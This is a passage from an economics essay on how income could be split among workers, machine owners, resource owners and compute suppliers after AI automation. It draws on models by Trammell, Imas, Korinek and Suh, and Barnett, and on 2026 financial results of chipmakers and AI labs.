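Suppose that machines produce a hundred times as much as before, while people supply the same number of hours of human service. As in the earlier example, human services start with 20 percent of consumer spending. What happens to that share depends on how quickly people tire of automated goods. Let θ be the percentage by which the value of one more automated good falls, relative to an hour of human service, when output rises by 1 percent. If h is the starting share of human services, the new share h′ satisfies

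h′/(1 − h′) = [h/(1 − h)] × 100^(θ − 1)

| θ | Price of automated goods relative to human services | Human services' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls to 1/10 | 2% |
| 1 | falls to 1/100 | 20% |
| 1.5 | falls to 1/1,000 | 71% |

In the top row, people still value extra automated goods highly, so the price falls by less than output rises and most of the money goes to the owners of machines. In the bottom row, people have nearly all the automated goods they want. The price falls a thousandfold while output rises only a hundredfold, so spending on these goods relative to spending on human work falls to a tenth of what it was.

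Trammell gives a more striking illustration in his Forethought essay. Let K be the quantity of automated goods and L the quantity of human services, and let a person's wellbeing be

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Automated goods can provide up to ten units of wellbeing and human services at most one, and people can live well without any human services. Yet if K keeps growing and L does not, nearly all spending ends up going to human services, because wellbeing from automated goods approaches its limit of ten units and further goods add almost nothing.

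We cannot predict where the labour share will end up from a fall in the early stages of automation. For example, with L fixed at 1, human services receive 29 percent of spending when K is 0.1, 9 percent when K is 1, and 99 percent when K is 10.

In this example, human services are also a luxury. Forethought calculates that if the average person has 5 units of automated goods and 1 unit of human services, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human services, while the very richest spend about five sixths of their money on them. Workers would then depend mainly on well-off customers.

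### New goods and the limits of demand

Trammell constructed this case to show that labour's share could rise, but he doesn't think it will. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, but a song would still need a singer, so singers would end up with most of the income. A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their income on singers. Technology made the old goods cheaper, but it also created new goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

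To include such inventions, Trammell replaces the first part of the formula with N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where a higher N means that more wellbeing is available from machines. We can think of N as the number of different kinds of automated goods. Suppose there are 10 kinds, with one unit of each, and human services have 9 percent of spending. Now output rises a hundredfold:

| Kinds of automated goods after the rise | Human services' share of spending |
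|---|---|
| 10 (nothing new) | nearly 100% |
| About 180 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Human services keep their share only if the number of kinds of product grows about eighteenfold. If it grows faster, their share falls, even though output is growing much faster than variety. New kinds of human service would not help much, because the number of hours people can work is fixed. Even an unlimited number of new services would raise the share in the bottom row only from 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

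This can happen even to a product that people are loyal to. Only one company can make Coca-Cola Original, but its share of US soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today, according to Forethought. As people spent more on soda, developing other drinks became profitable. Trammell suspects that being human will protect workers as little as a famous brand protects its owner. He grants that he could be wrong, since even an enormous research effort might never produce a robot that people would rather watch than Lionel Messi.

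Imas, by contrast, argues that factories put artisans out of work when most households were poor and a machine-made shirt met the need for clothing at a fraction of the price. He expects spending to turn back towards things that people make once factory goods take up little of a household's budget. As evidence of what richer people want, he points out that billionaires buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. He also thinks singers and artists are the wrong comparison, because teaching, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

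Trammell answered in a comment on Imas's essay that today's billionaires can choose only among today's goods. Someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income may have spent a lot on servants and musicians, but that spending would have been a bad predictor of the budget of an American earning $40,000 in 2026. This seems right, and it applies to Hubmer's household data too. Comparing rich and poor people at one time shows how spending changes with income when the available goods stay the same, but Trammell expects AI to change those goods.

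Imas's essay partly avoids the dispute by asking the narrower question of where spending and jobs go as AI makes existing goods cheap. Trammell replied that the long-run labour share also depends on new goods. In the conversation with Patel, Imas accepted that labour's share would go to zero if the variety of automated goods grew fast enough and the variety of human services did not. They still disagree about whether the variety of automated goods will grow that fast, and nobody has data on goods that don't exist yet.

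New goods can also compete with human services for people's time, since customers could spend an hour with a human tutor or performer on something else. Forethought gives the example of passengers who prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber. They would not take more Uber rides even if the rides were free, because the time in the car matters more to them than the fare. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might turn down human performances at any price. This argument is more persuasive for entertainment than for childcare, which frees up the customer's time.

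### Savers who never have enough

People invest income as well as spend it, and investment has long supported wages because workers had to build the factories. After full automation, robots would build them, and wages would come only from consumer spending. If human services took 71 percent of consumer spending, as in the last row of the first table, but people consumed only 10 percent of all income and invested the rest in machines, labour would receive at most about 7 percent of income.

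Trammell thinks something like this could happen because some people always want more capital. They might want to explore space, extend their lives, win political influence or be richer than their rivals. In his Forethought essay he adds a utilitarian who can turn capital into happy artificial minds and values each new one as much as the last. People like this save more than others and so end up owning most wealth. Their spending then determines how the economy's income is divided, and in principle two people competing to own the most capital could push labour's share to zero. Patel told his guests that firms could have the same effect, since firms that keep reinvesting will outgrow those that don't.

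Imas gave several answers in the interview with Patel. He said that rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration as well as money, that many ended up building libraries, and that they eventually die. He also argued that if people have had enough of automated goods, the return on capital will be low, so the rich will have less reason to invest and will consume more. Patel doubted that returns could be low in an explosively growing economy, but Trammell agreed with Imas. If one robot could become 100 robots in a year while the price of a robot fell by 99 percent relative to a ballet ticket, its owner could buy no more ballet tickets at the end of the year than at the start.

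But low returns would not stop someone who wants the robots for their own sake. Imas agreed that Trammell's argument works for such a person, but he doubts that many people are like this. Trammell replied that such people have always existed, and that their fortunes never took over the economy because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. Imas also accepted that much of his account would change if people could live forever.

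### Who would be paid

Even if customers spend heavily on human services, only part of that money goes to workers. A restaurant bill also pays for the food, the building and the owner's profit. According to figures in the Forethought essay, arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 percent of US GDP, but wages in the sector come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Imas says a tailor or teacher may still be "selling relational labor to capital". The company that employs them could keep much of what customers pay for the human touch, especially if it owns the brand or controls access to customers.

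How widely the wages are shared depends largely on how many customers one person can serve. A nurse can look after only a few patients at a time, so more demand for nursing means jobs for more nurses. A singer can perform for a stadium or for millions of people online, so most of the money can go to a few stars. Forethought warns that labour's share could stay well above zero just because a few top entertainers earn so much, while everyone else's wages dwindle as a share of GDP. Imas expects most of the jobs to be more like the nurse's than the singer's. He writes that workers won't need to be Picasso, as long as customers value their involvement.

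Pay would also depend on how many people wanted these jobs. If displaced workers doubled the number of people in relational services and customers spent no more than before, average pay would halve. Imas told Patel about American telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared between 1920 and 1940. Most found other work, but at lower pay. Total wages could also fall while pay per job rose. If nine in ten jobs disappeared and pay in the rest doubled, total wages would fall by 80 percent. A high wage for human tutors or therapists would therefore be weak evidence of how workers in general were doing.

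Governments pay for much of the teaching and nursing in rich countries, so consumer demand will not determine how many of these jobs exist. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) compares two rules a government might follow. Under the first, it keeps the amount of public services fixed, so their share of spending falls whenever the economy grows faster than the cost of providing them. If output triples and the cost of each nurse doubles, the share of national spending that goes to the same number of nurses falls by a third. Under the second, the government provides what households would have bought at cost, so the share depends on people's preferences, as Imas assumes. Under the fixed rule, nurses could become a smaller part of the economy even if patients wanted many more of them.

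Imas is optimistic only about rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the shift to human services. Many developing countries depend on making commodities for richer ones. If automation lets rich countries make those goods at home, workers in the poorer countries lose their jobs, and people nearby may not have the money to hire them for other work.

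## Land, energy and minerals as the lasting limit

Land, energy and minerals, like human company, may be things that machines can't make plentiful. Their owners need no skills to benefit from that scarcity. If these resources end up limiting production, their owners could take income that would otherwise go to the owners of machines.

It is hard to predict which resource will matter most. Korinek and Suh expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks in the short term, but companies can build more of both, as well as more power plants and grid connections, though they can't make more of the rare earth minerals that go into chips. A shortage of one mineral may not last, because engineers can often redesign a product to work without that mineral, and the human brain shows that powerful computing is possible with common elements. Land and energy in general have no obvious substitute, and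 Korinek and Suh suggest that energy or matter itself may be the ultimate limit.

### How a fixed resource stops the growth of machines

In Korinek and Suh's basic model, output after labour loses its scarcity is A(K + L), so each new machine adds as much as the last. They then extend the model with a resource in fixed supply:

Y = A(K + L)^α M^(1 − α)

M is the amount of the resource, and its owners receive the fraction 1 − α of all income. Machines and workers share the rest. A unit of labour still earns the same as a unit of capital, but both now earn

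w = R = αA × [M/(K + L)]^(1 − α)

In the simulation, α is 0.9. Each doubling of machines and workers therefore raises output by only 87 percent, so the return on each machine falls by about 7 percent.

With a fixed resource, savers keep adding machines until the return falls to their rate of impatience plus depreciation. Using the earlier values, that is 4 percent plus 10 percent, or 14 percent a year. Capital then stops accumulating, as Albrecht expects when production needs land, and growth ends unless technology keeps improving. Without the fixed resource, the return would stay at 50 percent and growth at 18 percent a year.

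A fixed resource makes workers worse off too. Labour keeps its premium only while machines can do less than K/(K + L) of all tasks. In the basic model, wages could rise indefinitely if automation was slow, because capital could grow fast enough to keep this threshold above the share of tasks automated. The fixed resource caps K, and therefore the threshold. If automation keeps approaching 100 percent of tasks, it must pass the threshold in finite time, even if some tasks always remain for people.

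Korinek and Suh simulate an economy that has a fixed resource and automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour loses its premium after 25. The wage eventually settles at 0.14, the same as the return on a machine. In the model without a fixed resource, the wage stops falling at 0.5.

Those dates depend heavily on how plentiful the resource initially is and how fast automation proceeds, and "finite time" can be very long. Suppose that A is 0.5, there is one unit of the resource for each unit of labour, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Because the return falls so slowly, capital would have to reach about 118,000 units per unit of labour before savers stopped adding to it. The threshold would then be 99.999 percent of tasks, which automation would take more than a thousand years to reach. The limit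 is further away when the resource's share of income is smaller. With α at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the capital ceiling in this example drops from 118,000 units to a few hundred.

### What resource owners would own

Once the economy has stopped growing, labour income is small enough to ignore. If α is 0.9, machine owners receive $90 of every $100 of output and resource owners receive $10. Each dollar of machinery must earn 14 cents a year, so $90 a year supports $643 worth of machines. A tenth of the machines wear out each year, so their owners spend $64 on replacements and keep $26. Resource owners have nothing to replace, so they keep all $10. A buyer who wants a 4 percent return would pay $250 for land that brings in $10 a year forever.

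| Per $100 of annual output | Machines | Fixed resource |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income | $90 | $10 |
| Cost of replacement | $64 | $0 |
| Net income | $26 | $10 |
| Market value | $643 | $250 |
| Share of wealth | 72% | 28% |

A 10 percent share of gross income therefore corresponds to 28 percent of wealth and of net income. The gap widens if machines wear out or become obsolete faster. If they lost 30 percent of their value a year, as in the estimate for graphics chips that Trammell cites, resource owners would hold about 49 percent of wealth. If resource owners received only 5 percent of gross income and machines lost 10 percent a year, they would hold about 16 percent. These figures apply to resources that last, such as land. An oilfield is more like a machine, because it loses value as its owner pumps the oil.

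Land ownership would then matter far more than wages. In the example with 118,000 units of capital, resource owners receive about 1,800 for each unit of labour, while a worker earns 0.14. Someone with one ten-thousandth of the average landholding would make more from rent than from working full time. The collapse in wages would do little harm if everyone owned some land, but most people would have neither rent nor a useful wage if a few families owned all of it.

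### How much natural resources earn today

Korinek and Suh assume that 10 percent of income goes to natural resources, but the actual share is lower. In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2024) studied whether a larger population makes people poorer by spreading resources more thinly. They put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at less than 5 percent, and at about 3 percent in recent data. The share has shown no trend since 1970, although the world's population has doubled.

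Trammell relies on this figure when he argues that accumulated capital will matter more than resources for a long time. He notes that the share was much higher in the distant past but shows few signs of recovering. He also concludes that even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, these would bring them only about 5 percent of world income, perhaps for a long time. In practice, they do not own all the resources on their own territory. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example.

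To get their estimate, Eden and Kuruc add up the income from oil, gas, coal, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. They use the World Bank's estimates of rents for everything except farmland. For farmland, they multiply the value of farm output by the fraction of farming costs that goes to land, which is 20 to 30 percent. The result is small because farming is now a small part of the world economy. If farms produced 4 percent of world output and land received a quarter of that, farmland would account for 1 percent of income.

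They leave out urban land, and Trammell acknowledges in a footnote that the share is much higher if it is included. Eden and Kuruc exclude it on the grounds that its value comes from buildings and the people nearby, and that people could choose to make more of it. This makes sense for their purpose, because high rents in a city centre don't show that nature is limiting production.

This argument is less convincing for a study of inequality. People can build new cities, but they can't add plots to the middle of London. The owner of one of those plots collects a scarcity rent, like the owner of the better field in Ricardo's example. Landowners as a group therefore receive more than 5 percent of income today, even if most of that has little to do with the limits of nature.

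These urban rents might not survive automation. Trammell expects being near other people to add less to the value of land, although land under business parks could gain. He points out that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so homeowners have mostly paid for a building and a location near other people, neither of which robot factories and solar farms need. He thinks very rich people might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but not of ordinary houses around Kansas City. Homeowners may therefore gain much less from a land boom than the owners of empty land or exceptional locations.

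### Whether the share will stay small

A small share today does not rule out a large one later. What matters is how well machines can substitute for resources as machines multiply. If n is the factor by which machines grow relative to the resource, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between the two, the resource's share of income s changes to s′, where

s′/(1 − s′) = [s/(1 − s)] × n^((1 − σ)/σ)

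The formula in Korinek and Suh's extension is the special case where σ is 1 and the share never changes. The table shows what happens if the share starts at 5 percent and machines multiply a thousandfold while technology stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Resource share | Output | Resource owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 20 times as high | 385 times as high |
| 0.8 | 23% | 435 times as high | 1,990 times as high |
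| 1 | 5% | 708 times as high | 708 times as high |
| 2 | 0.2% | 905 times as high | 30 times as high |

Resource owners become richer in every row, even where their share of income falls almost to zero. In the top row they receive nearly all the income but earn less than in the next two rows, because the shortage keeps the whole economy smaller.

Investors would never build that many machines if σ were 0.5. If machines initially earn a 20 percent return and savers require 14 percent, building stops once the stock has grown about fivefold, and the resource share settles at about 20 percent. If σ is 1, the stock can grow more than a thousandfold before the return falls to 14 percent. Easy substitution therefore allows a long boom with small rents, while poor substitution ends the boom early, before rents make up most of the economy.

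Eden and Kuruc conclude that σ, the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and other inputs, has been close to 1. Since 1970, the world's labour and capital have grown much faster than its use of farmland, fresh water, timber or fish. Resources' share of income stayed flat as they became relatively scarcer, whereas it should have risen if they were hard to replace. In the United States, China and India, the share has fallen over the course of development. By Eden and Kuruc's formula, a falling share points to σ above 1, although they describe it as a sign that resources and other inputs are complements. Figures for single countries are also hard to interpret because a country can import the resources it lacks.

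A flat resource share does not prove that machines can easily replace resources. Eden and Kuruc cite work by John Hassler and colleagues showing that the share could also stay flat if resources were hard to replace but inventors kept finding ways to use less of them. In that case, the flat share would reflect the pace of invention, and it could rise if invention slowed.

The bigger problem is that full automation could take the economy far outside the range of the data. Eden and Kuruc calculate that if the supply of resources relative to labour and capital halved, the elasticity σ would have to be as low as about 0.2 for the resource share to rise from 3 to 30 percent. They consider this very unlikely. But if machines multiplied a thousandfold relative to resources, a σ of about 0.72 would be enough. They report little confidence in their results for populations much larger than today's,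 and the same doubt applies to an economy full of robots.

Trammell expects the share to rise to 100 percent eventually, if technology approaches its limits and people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. The share has been flat so far, so this would require σ to fall below 1 at some point. That could well happen, because although farmers and miners can use land more intensively for a while, a given area receives only so much sunlight. The data support his claim that rents may stay low for a long time much better than they support any estimate of when rents will rise.

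### Wages below subsistence

The most pessimistic conclusion about workers comes from Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI. He argues that once AGI can replace people in every job, each additional AGI adds to the supply of labour and reduces the value of everyone else's. His production function is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

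Here L includes both people and AGIs, K is ordinary physical capital, and W is land or any other resource that investment can't expand. If a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, a hundredfold increase in the workforce from AGIs lowers wages by 84 percent when nothing else changes. If physical capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by only 37 percent. The remaining loss comes from the shortage of land, which investment can't relieve.

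In the short run, most of the danger comes from a shortage of ordinary capital. Barnett thinks companies may be able to add AGIs much faster than they can build infrastructure. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project. Once construction catches up, land and energy become the main constraints.

In the agrarian economy, wages could not stay much below subsistence, because workers would starve and the survivors would earn more. AGI removes this floor. Owners can profitably add AGIs as long as each one earns more than it costs to run, and Barnett expects that cost to fall below what a person needs to live on. Computers could also compete with farms for land, which would make food more expensive just as wages fell.

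Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These are personal guesses rather than results from the model, and they take into account regulation that protects workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AGIs with management. They cover only wages, and he is broadly optimistic that people will still live well on investments, government benefits or charity.

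Barnett also gives the best reason to think the fall could be a long way off, which is that AGIs would do research and make everyone more productive. In the example above, a 58 percent rise in productivity would undo the 37 percent loss. When land receives a tenth of income, doubling productivity offsets a 1,024-fold increase in both labour and capital. If labour and capital doubled every four years, that increase would take 40 years. Barnett thinks technical progress could plausibly outweigh scarcity for many years after companies deploy AGI widely.

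He argues that it can't do so forever because physics limits what technology can achieve. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that progress must eventually slow, but it is little help in predicting when. His estimate for 2045 has to rest mostly on a shortage of physical capital, and his estimate for 2125 requires that AGIs use up most of the possible progress within a century.

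Korinek and Suh's model gives a further reason for pessimism. Technical progress makes both machines and workers more profitable, so owners build more machines until the return on them falls back to what savers require. If the economy grows steadily at 3 percent a year, savers require a return of 20 percent rather than 14, because people who expect to be richer later are less willing to save now. The wage is then 0.20 instead of 0.14, but it stays at that level however long growth continues. Steady technical progress therefore doesn't keep raising wages when production needs a fixed resource, although it does in the models without one. This result holds as long as a machine that can replace one worker keeps costing the same amount of output.

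Barnett's argument does not depend on people running out of useful work. Barnett agrees that AGI would not make human labour literally worthless, as *What about the horses* acknowledges in its reply to critics of an earlier argument for that claim.

### Why cheap goods need not make land expensive

Song's formula, given earlier, implies that cheaper automated goods raise the rent on a good in fixed supply only if people spend less on automated goods overall.

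First, each person divides spending between a fixed good, such as a good location, and a general resource that people can consume directly. The benefit from s units of the fixed good is β log s, and from z units of the general resource γ log z. With the fixed good at price p and the general resource at a price of 1, the last dollar spent on each must bring the same benefit, so

β/(ps) = γ/z, and therefore ps = (β/γ) × z

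Adding this up over everyone shows that total rent on the fixed good is β/γ times the total amount of the general resource that people consume directly.

Finally, whatever people don't consume directly goes into making automated goods. If there are M units of the general resource altogether (M no longer stands for minerals), and making X automated goods takes q units each, people consume M − qX directly. Total rent is therefore

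pS = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

where S is the fixed supply of the good and qX is total spending on automated goods.

If everyone is alike, whether rent rises depends on how quickly people tire of automated goods. Rent rises if a 1 percent increase in the quantity of these goods reduces the value of one more unit by more than 1 percent, and it falls if the reduction is smaller. In Song's simulation of a 100,000-fold increase in productivity, the price of the fixed good rose from about 2.8 to 9.9 when that reduction was 1.8 percent. When it was 0.6 percent, the price dropped from about 3.8 to almost zero, because people put nearly all of the general resource into automated goods. Human services depend on much the same thing in the previous section's examples, so landowners and human workers could both gain if people tire quickly of automated goods.

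A fall in rent need not make landowners poorer, because Song measures rent in units of the general resource. In the earlier example, rent fell from 60 to 40 when the price of automated goods halved and people bought three times as many. If an automated good cost 1 unit at first, the rent would have bought 60 of them before the change and 80 after it. Rent also has an upper limit in this model because M is fixed. In that example, it could never exceed 100, however cheap automated goods became.

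The result depends on several other assumptions. The model assumes that companies compete until the price of automated goods equals their cost, but a monopolist could keep the savings. It also assumes that everyone gives the fixed good and the general resource the same relative weight. If people differ, even a transfer from rich to poor can raise the price of land, provided the recipients would spend more of an extra dollar on it than the donors. The supply of the fixed good can't respond to a higher price in the model, although in reality people might build upwards or move elsewhere. The model also leaves out status, which could keep people bidding for the best locations long after they have enough of everything else.

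In Song's model, people use land only for their own enjoyment. The model assumes that making automated goods requires no land, which is its most important assumption for the economies that Korinek and Suh describe. If solar farms, mines and robot factories also need land, part of what consumers spend on automated goods goes to landowners. Rising demand for those goods could then raise rents in the case where Song's formula implies that they fall.

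## Chips, power and models: who earns the profits now

In 2026, the scarcest inputs to AI were mostly things that more investment can produce, such as processors, memory chips and data centres with a working power supply. The AI industry is therefore a small test of the idea that income goes to whatever is scarce. If the idea is right, companies that sell those inputs should earn more than companies that make the most capable models.

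Once AI can do most work, anyone with some money can buy finished work such as a legal brief, software or an engineering plan. Competition pushes the price of that work down towards its cost, and the profit moves to whatever limits how much of it the economy can produce. When companies relieve one limit, they run into another. If chips become plentiful, the next limit may be electricity, and after that perhaps refined minerals.

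This argument implies that "capital" is too broad a category for predicting who gains. A memory factory and a chain of cafés are both capital, but only the factory's owner profits from a shortage of memory. Their interests could even conflict. A collapse in wages would hurt cafés, supermarkets and advertising companies, which need ordinary people to have money to spend, much more than a chip maker, which can sell to other owners of machines.

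Cheap expertise could also remove an advantage of the rich. Today the richer side in a lawsuit can hire more lawyers and drag out the case until the other side gives up, but this tactic works less well against an opponent with a capable AI.

Capital as a whole would still matter, since chip factories and power plants are capital too, and rich people can buy shares in the next bottleneck. But once other investors expect a shortage, the share price already includes much of the gain, so most of the gain goes to whoever owned the business before the price rose.

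### How long a shortage pays

Suppose a memory factory costs $10 billion, and its owner needs $1.5 billion a year to cover wear and a normal return. During a shortage it earns $6 billion a year. The extra $4.5 billion is scarcity rent, and it gives other companies a reason to build. If building takes three years, the first owner collects $13.5 billion in rent, more than the factory cost, before the new supply brings prices down. If the other companies build too much, every factory may earn less than $1.5 billion a year for a while, as has often happened in the memory industry.

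A temporary rent can therefore be very large if building is slow. Chipmaking equipment now takes one to two years to arrive, according to an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026). The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, partly because new factories take so long to build. Electricity can take even longer. US power projects that opened in the early 2020s typically did so around five years after applying to connect to the grid.

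The rent also depends on demand, and Song shows how much with two versions of the same model. In the first, a fixed stock of compute works together with a general resource that stands for all other inputs. If the two inputs are equally important, the rent on compute is

R = X² / (A²K)

where X is the amount of automated output that people want, K is the stock of compute and A is productivity. Song holds X fixed. If the rent starts at 100, doubling productivity lowers it to 25, and a tenfold increase lowers it to 1. Nobody has built any more chips, but each chip does so much that people no longer pay much for another.

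The second version has a hard limit on how much output existing compute can deliver. Suppose data centres can complete 10 million jobs a day and buyers will pay $5 each for that many. If each job has $1 in other costs, the owners of the data centres keep $4 a job, or $40 million a day. If better technology cuts those costs to 10 cents, the price stays at $5 because the number of jobs can't increase, and the owners make $49 million a day. In Song's simulations, the rent on compute falls from 64 to almost zero in the first version and rises from 446 to 607 in the second.

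This also affects inequality. In the second simulation, someone who owns an extra 10 percent of all compute ends up with about 3 percent more of the scarce good, such as land, whereas in the first, owning compute eventually makes no difference.

The rent vanishes in the first version because total spending on automated output vanishes. Owners of compute always receive the same fraction of that spending, so their rent would not fall if people bought enough extra output as prices fell. In practice, this depends on whether demand for computing grows as fast as supply. For decades it didn't, so computing's share of the economy shrank. Patel thought AI might reverse this, because a smarter model can do more valuable work on the same chip.

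### Profits along the supply chain

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia made $77.5 billion in operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business). SK Hynix, which supplies memory for AI chips, made $62.8 billion (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Both leading AI labs made operating losses.

| Billions of dollars, third quarter | Revenue | Operating result | Operating result per $100 of revenue | Net result |
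|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 115.8 | 77.5 | $67 | 65.3 |
| SK Hynix | about 79 | 62.8 | $80 | about 30 |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | −$3 | −23.3 |
| OpenAI | 10.0 | −10.9, before stock pay | −$109 | not public |

SK Hynix's profits look most like a scarcity rent. Its revenue rose by 328 percent in a year and its operating profit by 632 percent, which implies its costs rose by only about 63 percent. Its operating margin rose from roughly 47 to 80 percent. With the same costs and a 47 percent margin, the company would have made about $14 billion instead of $62.8 billion. It did sell more of its advanced products, which earn more, but the average price of DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers, also rose by nearly 30 percent in one quarter.

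Nvidia's profits are harder to classify. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 73.4 to 74.8 percent while its sales doubled. A passing shortage does not easily explain such a steady margin. Nvidia also has chip designs and software that rivals struggle to match, so part of its profit is a return on capability, though not the capability of an AI model. The company expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72 percent in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Expensive memory could explain the drop, but so could the cost of launching a new generation of chips.

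SK Hynix is trying to prolong the rent it earns from scarce memory chips by signing supply agreements, usually for five years, with 14 large customers, as 董 (2026) reported in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. The agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 and include deposits and agreed price ranges. The company says that, counting orders still under negotiation, its main products are effectively sold out through 2029, and that customers want more than twice what it can supply. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, sees the industry moving, at least for now, from its usual boom and bust to steadier business under contract.

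Long contracts keep money coming in after market prices fall, but they also make it less risky to build factories. SK Hynix plans to invest significantly more in 2027. Its managers argue that extra factories won't add much supply, because each high-performance chip takes more resources to make. This may be true, but they benefit if customers believe it. Some customers are also using less memory per AI chip by switching from stacks of 12 layers to stacks of 8, so the same amount of memory goes into more chips.

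Investors seem to doubt that the shortage will last. SK Hynix shares cost only 3.1 times the company's projected 2027 earnings, so a buyer would recover the price in about three years if profits stayed at that level. Such a low price makes sense mainly if investors expect profits to fall a lot.

### When the rent on a chip starts to fall

Chip rents can fall when new supply arrives. For most of 2026, AI labs and big cloud companies locked up almost all new chips in contracts of up to five years, leaving few for anyone who wanted a shorter lease. Then in November, rents for Nvidia's top B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10 percent, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗* (2026).

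New computing capacity was coming from several sources at once. Nvidia's partners were adding over 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX was building as much as 3 gigawatts. New US export rules also left owners of about 300 megawatts looking for tenants to replace their overseas customers.

SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from at least $15 to between $10 and $12 an hour per chip, as SpaceX资讯 (2026) reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about the lower price, so the cut removed most of the premium that small customers had paid to get chips. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX then offered to others at 23 percent below the market rent.

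The shortage hadn't ended, though. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections between the chips, and that the falls were mainly in clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. He was renting out chips and also looking to rent some to run SpaceX's own AI model. He would consider only chips that were already switched on, which suggests that much of the shortage was in finished data centres with power.

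Rents were also still high. A B300 rented for $10.85 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rented constantly at that rate, it would bring in about $95,000 a year. That revenue also has to cover the server, building and electricity, but it is well above the $60,000 that Korinek gave as the price of a GB200 in 2024.

Small movements in these prices mean little, because different measures disagree. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the older H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Patel's observation that H100s were more expensive than three years earlier may therefore depend on which price he used.

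### Why the AI labs report losses

Most of Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion has little to do with selling AI. The company had borrowed money through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase in what the company owes as a loss. If a note could be exchanged for shares worth $100 last quarter and $150 now, the company records a loss of $50 without paying anyone. Part of Anthropic's loss therefore came from investors valuing the company more highly. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the company's $104 billion loss in the first nine months of 2026 to adjustments of this kind.

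Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives two causes from the company's filing. One was a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But the company mainly blamed short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute under long contracts. This is the clearest evidence in these accounts that money is moving from an AI lab to the owners of scarce compute.

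Anthropic has responded by committing to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year. Having secured supply will help the company if chips remain scarce. But if rents fall, it may have to keep paying shortage prices, in which case its suppliers will go on collecting the rent after the shortage has ended.

OpenAI's operating loss was much larger, at $10.9 billion. This excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), so the full loss was about $13.5 billion. The loss isn't the same as the cash OpenAI spent. OpenAI's revenue also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

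Net results can mislead for profitable companies too. SK Hynix's net profit fell by 58 percent from the second quarter despite a record operating profit, according to Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand*. The fall implies that its second-quarter net profit exceeded its revenue, which would require large gains from something other than selling memory.

Market values do not track current profits. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its stock market debut, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's valuation was about 25 times its annual revenue, and it made no profit. Investors were therefore pricing memory chip makers as if their profits would soon shrink, and the labs as if they would eventually earn a great deal.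 A lab's founders and early employees can become very rich on those expectations before the company makes a profit.

### Whether a lead in models can last

The labs' losses could reflect investment rather than weakness. A cloud company that buys chips spreads the cost over several years, but a lab generally has to expense research and training immediately, even if the resulting model will bring in money later. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, and OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue in one quarter.

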